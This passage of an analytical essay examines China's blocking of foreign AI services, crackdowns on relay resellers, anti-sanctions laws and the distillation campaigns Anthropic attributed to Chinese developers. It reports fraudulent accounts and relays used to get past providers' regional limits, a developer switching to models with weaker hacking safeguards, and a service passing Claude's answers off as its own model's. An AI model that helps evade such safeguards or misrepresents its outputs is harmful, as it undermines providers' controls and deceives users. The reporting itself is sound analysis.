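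The researchers tested 124,728 resolvers in China and concluded that the country was blocking 14 of the 61 sites. For nine of these, including ChatGPT, 97% or 98% of the answers were wrong. The false addresses often belonged to Facebook, Twitter or Dropbox. The other five sites mostly produced no answer at all, which the researchers traced to the settings of their own query system. They still thought these five were probably blocked, because correct answers were almost as rare as for the first nine.

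| Type of site | Blocked or probably blocked | Examples with no DNS block |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | ChatGPT, Llama, Character.AI | Claude, Google's Bard (now Gemini) |
| Sites for trying out several models | Poe, LMSYS's chatbot comparison site | Vercel's AI playground |
| Image generators | DreamStudio, Civitai, StarryAI, OpenArt | Midjourney |
| Study and writing tools | Course Hero, NovelAI, Writesonic | Grammarly, QuillBot, Wordtune |
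| Other | Hugging Face, DeepAI | Runway |

This list follows no obvious principle. Poe and the LMSYS site let visitors use ChatGPT, which could explain why China blocked them, but Berger and Shavitt could not explain why China treated similar image generators differently. China also left OpenAI's main website open while blocking ChatGPT.

A site in the right-hand column wasn't necessarily usable in China. OONI, a project that monitors internet censorship, found that China answered DNS queries for Bard correctly but then blocked the connection by another method. China may have blocked Claude the same way, and Anthropic was refusing Chinese users anyway. The list is also more than two years old.

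### The 2023 rules on public services

A company could get round the filter by offering a foreign model through a website inside China. But the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, apply to anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China, including providers based abroad. Providers must keep the model's answers within the state's content rules, which include upholding "core socialist values". If the service could influence public opinion, the provider must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, can have other agencies block it.

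The rules exempt companies and research institutions that use generative AI without offering it to the public. A Chinese bank can therefore use an OpenAI model to summarise its own documents, but it would need approval to offer the same model to customers in an app. This exemption may be why Microsoft cut off individual developers in October 2024 but not businesses.

### From fines to detention

The 2023 rules clearly cover relay services, which hold accounts with American providers, pass customers' requests through those accounts from a server abroad, and sell this access to the public without registering. ChinaTalk's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* describes such services as technically not allowed under the registration rules.

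The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and local authorities punished several website operators in the first half of 2024 for offering access to ChatGPT, Feng reports in *China names and shames agents offering unauthorised access to ChatGPT*. Tech Edition linked these penalties to the requirement that the authorities screen and register AI services before public release.

In May 2026, the operator of a Shanghai relay, who uses the online name Guapi, announced that he was closing it. He wrote that the police had detained him for 37 days for illegally obtaining access to models and had then released him on bail, according to China Newsweek's *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (2026). He expected to be convicted, had handed over his proceeds and could not refund his customers' balances. Since he posted the notice in May, the police must have detained him by late April, before the CAC announced a national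 campaign against abuses of AI applications on 30 April.

The campaign was to last four months. On 8 June, while it was under way, the Ministry of State Security published a warning about relays. According to Global Times' *China's top state security authority warns of privacy and data risks*, the ministry said some operators lacked the proper qualifications, resold customers' data, or passed off cheap models as expensive ones. It said some also sent data abroad without the security assessment that Chinese law requires, which could leak business or state secrets.

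The ministry advised users to choose authorised platforms, remove sensitive details from what they send and change their keys regularly, but it did not tell them to stop using foreign models. It acknowledged that relays had filled a gap in the market, according to 王 (2026) in *警惕“AI中转站”数据安全风险 防范要点请牢记*, a report by the state broadcaster CCTV.

Distributors that supply smaller relays soon began asking for an internet content provider licence, China Newsweek reported. Applicants need a registered company with capital of at least 1 million yuan, which rules out most people who run a relay from home.

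Pressure on resellers increased around the start of August. *AI中转站的生死一梦*, an 18 August column on the Chinese technology site TMTPost (钛媒体), describes an operator who deleted his accounts and closed his online shop after police took a fellow operator away for questioning. It also reports that the authorities had shut down a number of sites and taken criminal measures against their operators, but it cites no official source. 田's *清查AI中转站*, a 12 August opinion article in the Singaporean newspaper Zaobao, also describes a recent round of checks on relays that offer GPT and Claude. 田 warned small developers that their relay service could stop without notice if the authorities summoned its operator.

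### The legal grounds

In public, officials have mainly cited licensing and data protection, while the Shanghai case concerns how the operator got his access. Guapi admitted using illegal technical means to obtain models cheaply. Another operator, quoted by China Newsweek under a false name, argued that running a relay was legal in itself and that only people who used methods such as stolen credit cards or mass-registered accounts were at risk.

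Shao Shiwei, a criminal lawyer in Shanghai, gave the magazine a stricter interpretation of the law. American providers check access tokens, device details and network addresses to decide whom to serve. She said that someone who reverse-engineers their systems to get past these checks could be guilty under Chinese law of breaking into a computer system, or of supplying tools for it. She estimated that a medium-sized operator with 500,000 yuan in monthly turnover and more than 10,000 users could face three to seven years in prison.

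On this reading, Chinese criminal law would protect Anthropic's country block, because the barriers that an operator may not bypass include the company's checks on network addresses. It is unclear whether a court would apply the law to someone who only bought and shared an account.

Sending customers' data abroad is a separate problem. If a programmer in Chengdu pastes her employer's code into a relay that forwards it to Claude, the code leaves the country. Shao noted that China's data laws do not exempt small companies. Above a certain volume, the relay's operator needs a government assessment, a standard contract with the foreign recipient, or a certificate.

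A relay that sells only Chinese models can operate legally if it gets a licence and signs contracts with the models' developers. Shao saw no fully legal way to resell GPT or Claude to the public in mainland China, because their American developers authorise no agents there.

### How many relays closed

People in the trade estimated that 60% to 70% of the relays that users could find online disappeared within three months of May, according to 钛媒体. Ordinary turnover could explain most of these closures, because many relays never last long. The same column mentions a security team that rechecked a group of relays after six months and found that more than 70% of their addresses no longer worked, which at a steady rate is a loss of about 45% every three months. Those six months may have included part of the crackdown, however, so ordinary turnover may be lower than this.

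The market survived the crackdown. The security company Team Cymru counted more than 80,000 relay servers, according to Help Net Security's *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region* (2026). In one group of 304 relays hosted in the United States, it saw connections from more than 4,000 addresses in mainland China and Hong Kong over eight days in late August. It is unclear whether the crackdown had reduced traffic, because Team Cymru did not publish a comparable count from before May. The servers may also belong to far fewer operators, since one operator can run many.

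In September the CAC turned to much larger companies, seven Chinese AI developers that Anthropic had accused in a 10 September report of secretly passing their customers' requests to Claude. The CAC summoned all seven and concentrated on DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, according to Stan's *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (2026). Officials visited both companies' offices to question executives and staff. The officials feared that military, police and corporate information had reached the United States and that this broke China's data laws, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks*. Both articles rely on a report that The Information published on 22 September, when the investigation was still open and the CAC had not decided on any penalty.

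### Four combinations of provider and state

A provider can serve a country or refuse it, and the country's government can allow or block the service:

| | State allows access | State blocks access |
|---|---|---|
| Provider serves the country | Singapore | Italy in April 2023 |
| Provider refuses the country | Hong Kong, Russia | Mainland China |

In Singapore, a user simply opens an account. If she can't, the reason probably concerns her in particular, such as who owns her employer.

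Italy shows that a state can block a service without filtering its own networks. On 30 March 2023, the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, partly because it doubted that the company had a legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models. In response, OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT in Italy until 28 April. Italians who wanted the service back could petition the authority, and a court could review its order.

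A government can also block a single service in a country with many other restrictions. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, did not exclude Chinese users, and Chinese companies published models on it. Yet 98% of the answers Berger and Shavitt received for the site from China were wrong.

In Hong Kong, the same study found that only 0.2% of resolvers gave a wrong answer for ChatGPT, so there is probably no official block. Google's opening of Gemini to the city in March 2026 is more recent evidence of this, since residents needed only Google's permission to use it. American companies are therefore mainly responsible for the remaining blocks. Hong Kong users can usually reach these services with a VPN, but they may lose their accounts, as many did in October 2026.

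The Russian government seems to tolerate foreign models, though it is much less open than Hong Kong's. Berger and Shavitt tested more than 59,000 resolvers in Russia in April 2024 and found no nationwide block on any of the 61 sites. Some networks blocked Course Hero and Llama, but ChatGPT and Claude were not among the blocked sites. Llama was on a website belonging to Meta, whose social networks Russia had banned in 2022.

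Russian companies openly sell access to American models. In August 2026, the cloud provider Timeweb Cloud advertised a single connection to almost 70 models, including several from OpenAI and Google, according to CNews' *Timeweb Cloud AI Gateway открыл доступ к 70 моделям через единый API* (2026). The company reported that the number of users had grown by 40% that month and offered them a discount. It probably wouldn't advertise the service in the trade press if it expected the police to close it. This doesn't prove that Russian law permits the service, and the government could change its mind. For now, though, OpenAI is mostly responsible for Russians being unable to open ChatGPT directly.

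A user in mainland China faces two blocks, the national filter and OpenAI's own restriction. A VPN that gets her request through the filter may still not get it past OpenAI. Each side can fairly say that lifting its block alone would not give her access, but that doesn't excuse either of them, since each made its decision separately.

### Whether the two blocks strengthen each other

Relay services face pressure from both the Chinese authorities and American AI companies. According to 钛媒体, relays shut down in three ways: the authorities close them, their operators get scared and disappear, or the American providers ban the accounts that supply them. Team Cymru also gave the addresses of the relays it found to the affected AI companies. An operator in Shanghai therefore has to hide his accounts from Anthropic and his business from the police, and measures that help with one may not help with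 the other.

There is no sign that Anthropic and the Chinese government coordinate. Anthropic worries about what people in China could do with Claude, while the government worries about what Claude's users are sending to America. But the CAC's September investigation began with a document that Anthropic had published for its own reasons, and the examples in it led the regulator to DeepSeek and Moonshot.

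The combined pressure has limits, because a relay can move to a foreign host and a new web address within days. It may also drive out the more visible operators first, leaving customers with those who are harder to trace. Figures from late August suggest the pressure made access less reliable without stopping it.

### Whether a provider's exit makes a state ban unnecessary

If a company refuses to serve a country, that country's government may not need to ban the service. The government would then avoid an unpopular decision and would never have to explain publicly why it had refused a foreign company's application.

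The results for Claude and Hugging Face fit this idea. Anthropic refused Chinese users in 2024, and the DNS study found no block on its site. Hugging Face accepted Chinese users, and the state blocked it. ChatGPT is an exception, because China blocked it even though OpenAI had excluded mainland China from the start, probably because so many people were reaching it through VPNs. The state left Midjourney and Grammarly open, so it was not blocking every popular foreign tool.

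The 2023 rules matter more than the filter because they would still apply if the American companies stopped blocking China. Apple offers ChatGPT on iPhones in other countries, but for iPhones sold in China it turned to Alibaba's models, as Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, confirmed in February 2025. An American provider that wanted to operate in China would probably face the same obstacle as Apple. The American companies' exit saves the Chinese government some trouble, but the government had already made rules that could keep them out.

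### Refusal as an argument for self-reliance

A government can also cite a foreign company's refusal as a reason the country needs its own models. This argument is easy to make in China, where businesses that depended on OpenAI got 15 days' notice in June 2024 to change their software. But there is little evidence that the refusals caused China's policy. In 2017, five years before ChatGPT was released, the government adopted its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. When Xi Jinping called for self-reliance in AI at a Politburo meeting in April 2025, he stressed advanced chips and basic software, both of which had been subject to US government controls.

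Official statements about relays do not use the argument much either. The Ministry of State Security wrote about data leaks and fraud, and did not cite the American companies' refusals as a reason to use Chinese models. NDTV Profit's *China Probes AI Startups DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Claude Data Routing, Breaches* reports that Chinese officials have described American accusations against the country's AI companies as an attempt to suppress its industry. Those accusations were about copying, not access.

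Many developers were not persuaded. TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* describes Chinese developers looking for cheap access to American models while companies in the United States adopted DeepSeek's. The refusals probably gave Chinese officials a convenient example to support a policy they already had.

### Laws against obeying foreign sanctions

Some governments forbid companies from complying with another country's sanctions. A provider that obeys US law by refusing a customer could therefore break the law elsewhere.

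The EU Blocking Statute, Regulation 2271/96, is the oldest of the laws that could matter here. The EU adopted it in 1996 to counter US measures on Cuba, Iran and Libya, and updated it in 2018 after President Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran. It prohibits companies established in the EU from complying with the US laws listed in its annex. A company can ask the European Commission for an exemption if disobeying those laws would seriously damage its interests.

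The statute could matter to the Madrid office of a Cuban airline, because OpenAI and Anthropic serve European customers through Irish companies, which the statute covers even though their owners are American. An Irish company that refused the airline because of the US embargo could break EU law, but accepting it could break US law, which also binds foreign subsidiaries of American companies. The statute would not help a student in Tehran or Havana, because she would be dealing with an American company outside the EU.

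The European Court of Justice considered a similar refusal in *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland* (2021). The German telephone company had cancelled the phone and internet contracts of an Iranian bank's Hamburg branch. The court held that the EU's blocking statute applies even if no US authority has ordered a company to act. A company may normally end a contract without giving reasons, but if the evidence suggests it was obeying US sanctions, it has to prove it had another reason. The court also allowed judges to weigh the losses the company would suffer by disobeying the United States.

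The statute doesn't cover a purely voluntary policy, so an Irish subsidiary could refuse the Cuban airline because of fraud or unpaid bills. But after the Bank Melli ruling, a provider can't count on keeping its reasons private, as AI companies mostly do with their country lists. The annex doesn't cover US sanctions on Russia or US export controls on China. The EU restored many of its own sanctions on Iran in September 2025, so EU law may now give a company a reason to refuse some Iranian customers.

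In January 2021, China's Ministry of Commerce issued **blocking rules** covering foreign laws that improperly stop Chinese people or companies from doing normal business with a third country. A Chinese company affected by such a law has to report it within 30 days, and the ministry can then issue an order forbidding compliance. Someone who loses money because another party obeyed the foreign law despite the order can sue for damages.

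These rules fit the new US restriction on data centres better than an AI company's country list. If a data centre operator in Malaysia turned ByteDance away for lack of a US licence, an American rule would interfere with a Chinese company's business in a third country. When Anthropic refuses a customer in Shanghai under its own policy, no third country or foreign law is involved.

The **Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law** of June 2021 is broader, covering discriminatory measures that foreign states take against Chinese citizens and organisations. Article 12 forbids anyone to carry out or assist such measures and lets victims sue in a Chinese court. The government can also freeze the assets of people and organisations involved in the measures and ban dealings with them. Regulations of March 2025 spelled out these powers, which extend to intellectual property and the supply of data.

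A claimant would still have to connect the refusal to a foreign state. Anthropic's ownership rule went further than any US law required, so Anthropic could argue that it was not carrying out a government measure. A Chinese lawyer might answer that the company's announcement cited legal and regulatory risks and the strategic interests of the United States and its allies. A catch-all article in the law also lets the government act against foreign organisations that endanger China's sovereignty, security or development interests, and officials could apply it to a voluntary policy.

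China's **Unreliable Entity List** is the Chinese measure that most closely fits a company's voluntary refusal to deal with Chinese customers. Under rules from 2020, the Ministry of Commerce can list a foreign company that cuts off normal dealings with Chinese businesses or discriminates against them, and can ban it from trading with or investing in China. In February 2025, the ministry listed PVH, the American owner of Calvin Klein, after accusing it of boycotting cotton from Xinjiang. US law restricts imports from the region, which gave PVH some legal reasons to avoid the cotton, but the ministry treated the alleged boycott as the company's own conduct.

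No government or customer appears to have used any of these laws against an AI provider for refusing to serve a country. Doing so in China may achieve little. Anthropic and OpenAI do not sell their services there, so a trade ban would cost them far less than it would cost a clothing company with Chinese shops and suppliers. Microsoft has much more to lose in China, but it kept selling OpenAI's models to Chinese businesses.

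## Distillation: whether blocking slows rival developers

Anthropic refused Chinese-owned companies partly because it feared distillation. If Chinese developers depend on distillation to improve their models, an effective block could slow them down. In 2026 Anthropic accused seven of these developers of distilling Claude on a huge scale, although its rules barred them all from using the model.

### How a student model learns from a teacher

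To distil a model, a developer sends it a large number of prompts, saves the answers and trains a second model to produce similar ones. The first model is called the teacher and the second the student. Companies routinely do this with their own models. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, gives the example of Google, which makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger ones.

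A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and then picks one. A developer who sees only the teacher's text can train the student to give a high probability to whichever token the teacher picked. In symbols, the training minimises

−Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is the prompt, yₜ is the teacher's token at step t, and q is the probability the student gave that token.

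A developer who can also see the teacher's probabilities, p, can train the student to match all of them:

−Σₜ Σᵥ p(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) log q(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The inner sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. This method is close to the original, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean of Google described in 2015.

Suppose the teacher gives "so" a probability of 70%, "therefore" 20% and "but" 10%, while the student gives them 50%, 30% and 20%. With the full probabilities, the student's loss at this step is 0.89, which takes all three words into account. With text alone, the loss is 0.69, 1.20 or 1.61, depending on which word the teacher produced. Over many answers these losses also average 0.89, so both methods train the student towards the same target. But one answer doesn't show how likely the other words were, so a developer who has only text needs far more text.

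Customers of a commercial API generally get only text, not the probabilities that the full method needs, according to *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a February 2026 post by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert in the newsletter Interconnects. Providers also tend to hide the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, or show only a summary. A student model trained on final answers therefore gets little information about how the teacher model reached them. Much of the activity that Anthropic reported in 2026 was an effort to obtain that reasoning.

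### What transfers well and what doesn't

Developers usually train a language model on an enormous body of text, then fine-tune it on worked examples, and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and the training favours the successful attempts. In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert argues that another company's model is mainly useful for producing the worked examples.

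Distillation helps a developer most when it enters a field where it has little data of its own. Lambert gives the example of a benchmark of difficult physics problems on which American developers were far ahead. A rival could use an American model's answers to similar problems to start training its own model. The same was true in early 2026 of using software tools and working through long tasks, which Lambert thought Claude Opus 4.6 did better than any other model.

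Distillation helps less with reinforcement learning because the student model has to learn from its own attempts, not another model's answers. Generating those attempts takes most of the computing power at this stage. The developer also needs suitable tasks and a reliable way to check results. A teacher model can write tasks or grade attempts, but Lambert considers such grading messy and thinks a model like Claude Fable 5 is too expensive to use for it at scale. He therefore thinks distillation is becoming less important as developers get more of their models' ability from reinforcement learning.

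The AI researcher Beren (2026) similarly writes that answers from a leading model are an excellent way to start teaching a student model to reason, but are not the main cause of Chinese progress.

The strongest model isn't always the best teacher either. Open projects that publish their training data have struggled to get better results by switching to stronger teachers, and Lambert reports that a smaller model often works best. If that is also true at the big Chinese companies, blocking their access to the newest Claude would slow them less than one might expect.

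Anthropic believes that more can transfer. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that, in the company's own experiments, distillation produced large gains in coding, tool use and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected. Anthropic also found that distillation could help a model gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects. It didn't give the size of these gains, so they are hard to weigh against the sceptics' arguments.

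Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, was far behind American models at exploiting software vulnerabilities. The Decoder took this as support for the accusation that Moonshot had distilled Claude. American models often refuse to help with hacking, so a model trained on their outputs would have had few good examples to copy. But that explanation doesn't fit well with Anthropic's finding that general reasoning carries over to hacking, and Moonshot may instead have done less training in this area. The result is also uncertain. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) acknowledged that it based K3's hacking score on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

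### The accusations

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent a memo to the House of Representatives' committee on China. In it, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on abilities that OpenAI and other American companies had developed, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees had written programs to automatically collect American models' outputs, Just Security reports. Most of the activity OpenAI detected came from China, with occasional traces from Russia, according to Caixin Global (2026).

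Anthropic followed on 23 February with *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with Claude. MiniMax accounted for most of the messages. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. It evidently thought using the newest model as a teacher was worthwhile, despite the open projects' findings.

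In a letter to senators dated 10 June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of the largest known distillation campaign against it, Reuters reported. Anthropic counted more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts in about six weeks. The operators targeted Claude's abilities in software engineering and in carrying out tasks independently, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*.

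The September report covered seven developers: Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu AI, Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax. The accounts got past Anthropic's regional limits mainly by using false identities and relay services. The table gives Anthropic's figures where it published a count.

| Reported | Developer | Period | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts | Abilities sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | Not given | More than 150,000 | Part of the 24,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding politically sensitive topics |
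| February | Moonshot | Not given | More than 3.4 million | Part of the 24,000 | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| February | MiniMax | Not given | More than 13 million | Part of the 24,000 | Coding and tool use |
| June | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | More than 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | Software engineering, independent work |
| September | Alibaba | May to July | More than 151 million | More than 3,500 at the peak | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
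| September | Moonshot | May to July | More than 23 million | 5,380 in one network | Reasoning |
| September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | More than 12.1 million | Not given | Reasoning |
| September | Zhipu AI | 17 days in June and July | More than 3.4 million | 273 over ten days | Reasoning, hacking |
| September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 | More than 1,500 | Coding |

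The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods, so they can't be added together. But the second is so much larger that well over 100 million exchanges must have come after the period covered by the June letter, unless Anthropic later found earlier traffic it had missed.

In September, Anthropic reported that SenseTime had bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and that MiniMax had collected such records through a resale business it secretly owned. Anthropic did not say how many exchanges were involved in either case.

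The US government has made similar accusations. In April, the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI secrets, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published an advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Zhipu and StepFun. The agencies wrote that the campaigns had run since late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. They did not say that the Chinese government had directed the campaigns.

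### The replies from China

The accused companies have said little. Alibaba didn't immediately respond to Reuters in June, and none of the six companies in the September advisory answered The Next Web's request for comment. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax don't appear to have replied publicly to Anthropic's February accusations.

The Chinese government has been more forthcoming. Liu Chang, a spokesman for its embassy in Washington, called the September advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development. In July, after American officials threatened sanctions over Kimi K3, China's Ministry of Commerce said the accusations lacked "any actual evidence" (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). The ministry argued that Chinese models came out too soon after the American ones to depend on copying them. It also accused the United States of a double standard,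 because many American companies distil Chinese models.

The ministry is right that American developers also train on the output of Chinese models. Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model, Fortune (2026) reported. But Moonshot had published K2.5's weights for anyone to download, whereas Anthropic forbids customers to train competing models on Claude and doesn't admit Chinese companies at all. The double-standard argument is therefore a poor answer to the charge of using thousands of fraudulent accounts, though it is a good one to anyone who thinks distillation is wrong in itself. The ministry's claim that there is no evidence is also hard to maintain since Anthropic described the campaigns in detail in September, although Anthropic has not released the underlying records.

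### What follows for country blocks

The campaigns show that these companies valued access to Claude enough to go to considerable trouble and risk public embarrassment for it. They also show that blocking by country doesn't stop a determined company. The largest campaigns Anthropic has reported took place in 2026, after it added the ownership rule to its block on China.

Country blocks may still have made the campaigns slower and more expensive. Without them, Alibaba could have opened ordinary corporate accounts, and Anthropic would have had to prove a breach of its ban on training competitors before closing those accounts. The block gives Anthropic a simpler reason to close them. That matters because export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation (Osmonbekov, 2026), and a Chinese intellectual-property specialist told Caixin Global that neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines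 it.

Anthropic's best evidence that a defence changed a rival's behaviour concerns a safeguard in the model, not a country block. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to collect Fable 5's answers to hacking problems but gave up because the safeguards made the results so poor. Zhipu's researchers moved to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's best model, which they thought had weaker safeguards. So the safeguards protected Fable 5 but probably didn't stop Zhipu from getting similar data elsewhere.

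The US agencies recommended that companies improve their detection of distillation and share information with each other. They also suggested that providers subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers without telling them. A wrongly suspected customer would then get worse answers and have no way to know. Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to be on OpenAI's board, warned senators that many measures against distillation would obstruct ordinary business use.

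It is much harder to say how much of the Chinese models' ability came from Claude. Anthropic wrote in February that their progress depended on American models "in significant part". The US agencies went further and called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, CyberScoop reports. Toner told senators in April that the importance of distillation was unclear from public information, and that it was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers kept up. Anthropic and the agencies may know more about the traffic than she did, but records of what a company collected don't show how much its model improved.

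The volume of traffic has grown a lot since the early sceptical assessments. In February, Lambert reasonably expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect on its next model, but by July Anthropic was counting 80 times as many from DeepSeek in two weeks. Even in February, he took the Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns more seriously, estimating that they had produced 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, an open model he had worked on. At the same 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to between 1.5 trillion and 3.8 trillion tokens. That is hard to dismiss as a small experiment, although Alibaba may have trained on only a fraction of it.

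Some of the exchanges were engineering work rather than distillation. Alibaba also used Claude to build the software it trains models with, develop reinforcement learning tasks and research model designs. SenseTime had Claude launch and monitor training runs. A rival that loses access loses this help too. As models get better at AI research, losing it could come to matter more to rivals than losing training data, a possibility that the debate about distillation mostly overlooks.

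### How far behind Chinese developers are

By most estimates, Chinese models are four to eight months behind American ones. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind.

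Other estimates measure the gap between open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, and the leading closed ones. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so this gap roughly indicates how far Chinese developers trail. Epoch AI estimated that it has averaged four months since January 2026. The Decoder reports that Britain's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

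Kimi K3 then did better than many people in the United States had expected. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding in tests by the evaluator Arena. The headline overstated the result, because the coding test was narrow and K3 was weak at hacking. As of December 2026, the best Chinese models are still some months behind the best American ones.

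The gap therefore doesn't seem to have widened after OpenAI enforced its block in July 2024 or after Anthropic introduced its ownership rule in September 2025. If anything, it has narrowed. This is some evidence that the blocks, as the companies enforced them, didn't slow Chinese developers much, though the gap might have narrowed faster without them. It is only weak evidence of what a block without leaks would have done.

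A steady gap also has more than one possible explanation. A company that relied on distillation would always be somewhat behind, because it can't train on the outputs of a rival's model before that model is available. A company that did all its own research with fewer chips would also be somewhat behind.

According to Caixin Global's account of the September advisory, the agencies accused Moonshot of training K3 on a significant amount of data from Fable 5. But because of the June shutdown, the public had had access to Fable 5 for less than three weeks in total when Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3, and Anthropic's September report says Moonshot targeted Anthropic's Opus models. K3 could well have learned from those, which had been available for longer, so the Commerce Ministry's argument about short intervals does not rule out distillation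 from Opus.

### Chips, talent and published research

A shortage of advanced chips probably holds Chinese developers back more than the country blocks do. According to Lawfare, DeepSeek released V4 late because it tried and failed to train the model on Huawei's chips and had to go back to Nvidia's. A Chinese technology blogger attributed V4's lack of image and video abilities to limited computing power and money. The shortage may be easing. Fortune (2026) reported that Meituan, a food-delivery company, trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters entirely on Chinese-made chips.

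Chip controls also make access to Claude more valuable to Chinese companies. A company that can't buy enough chips to generate its own training data can pay for answers from a model that runs on someone else's chips. Lambert points out in Interconnects that this is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips. An effective block would therefore hurt these companies more than it would hurt a rival with plenty of chips. Anthropic adds that large-scale distillation also takes advanced chips, which is true, since the student model still has to train on the data.

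Talent partly explains the American lead. Epoch AI notes that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs, and that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. But China also has many very good researchers, and Toner told senators that it would be a mistake to assume their progress rested on theft alone.

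Developers who are behind can also learn in ways that a country block on Claude doesn't affect. They can read published research. Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and anyone could build on it. Ideas also spread when researchers change jobs, and some information leaks illegally. In January 2026, a US jury convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of stealing secrets about the company's AI chips.

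Interconnected, a newsletter about technology and China, predicts that losing access to American models would set Chinese developers back temporarily, and would hurt independent developers such as Moonshot most, because large technology companies have their own data. That seems plausible, but Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, ran the biggest distillation campaign that Anthropic has reported. Either its own data was not a good substitute for Claude's answers, or the answers were cheap enough to be worth collecting anyway.

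### Evidence that could isolate the effect of blocking

The effect of a block depends on how much access it really cuts off and what the rival would use instead. As a rough approximation:

months lost = share of useful access cut off × (months saved with Claude − months saved with the best substitute)

A large benefit from distillation doesn't imply a large benefit from blocking. Suppose Claude's answers save a Chinese developer three months, answers from an open model would save it two, and the block cuts off half of its useful access to Claude. The block then delays the developer by half a month, which is half of Claude's one-month advantage over the open model. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published good estimates of the real ones.

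Even this may overstate how much a leaky block slows a rival developer, because the first few million answers are probably more useful than the next few million. If a developer has already collected more than it can use, cutting its traffic in half may have almost no effect.

Researchers could measure the two savings with an experiment. They would fine-tune copies of one base model, one on Claude's answers, another on an open model's answers and a third on its own best answers. They would compare the copies after giving them all the same reinforcement learning, since that stage might wipe out an early advantage. They could then use Epoch AI's index to convert the difference into months. Anthropic could run this experiment legally, and its report suggests that it has already done part of it.

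Providers' records could help researchers estimate what share of access a block cuts off. If Anthropic closed most of a developer's accounts on a known date, researchers could check whether the developer's next model improved less in the abilities it had been copying from Claude than in others. This test requires the developer to actually lose access, which rarely happens. When Anthropic banned one group of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. The June shutdown of Fable 5 did cut off access to that model, but it was short and left the other Claude models available.

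Researchers would also have to check which model they were testing. Anthropic reported that Moonshot had passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's. Anyone who tested Kimi through Moonshot's service in that period might have been measuring Claude's ability instead. Researchers can avoid this problem by running Kimi's published weights on a machine Moonshot doesn't control.

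Chinese models occasionally claim to be Claude. Lambert explains that this happens because the model has learned from text in which Claude identifies itself. This is a sign of distillation, but it doesn't show how much the model gained from it, and the model could also have learned the claim from text by Claude that is common on the internet.

The Chinese developers' own training records would be the best evidence. Developers often train a model with and without a particular dataset to see whether it helps, so Alibaba or Moonshot may already know fairly precisely how much Claude's answers helped their models. A lawsuit might force them to disclose these results, but American AI companies have preferred to lobby the government, according to the specialist who spoke to Caixin Global.

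## What people in blocked countries use instead

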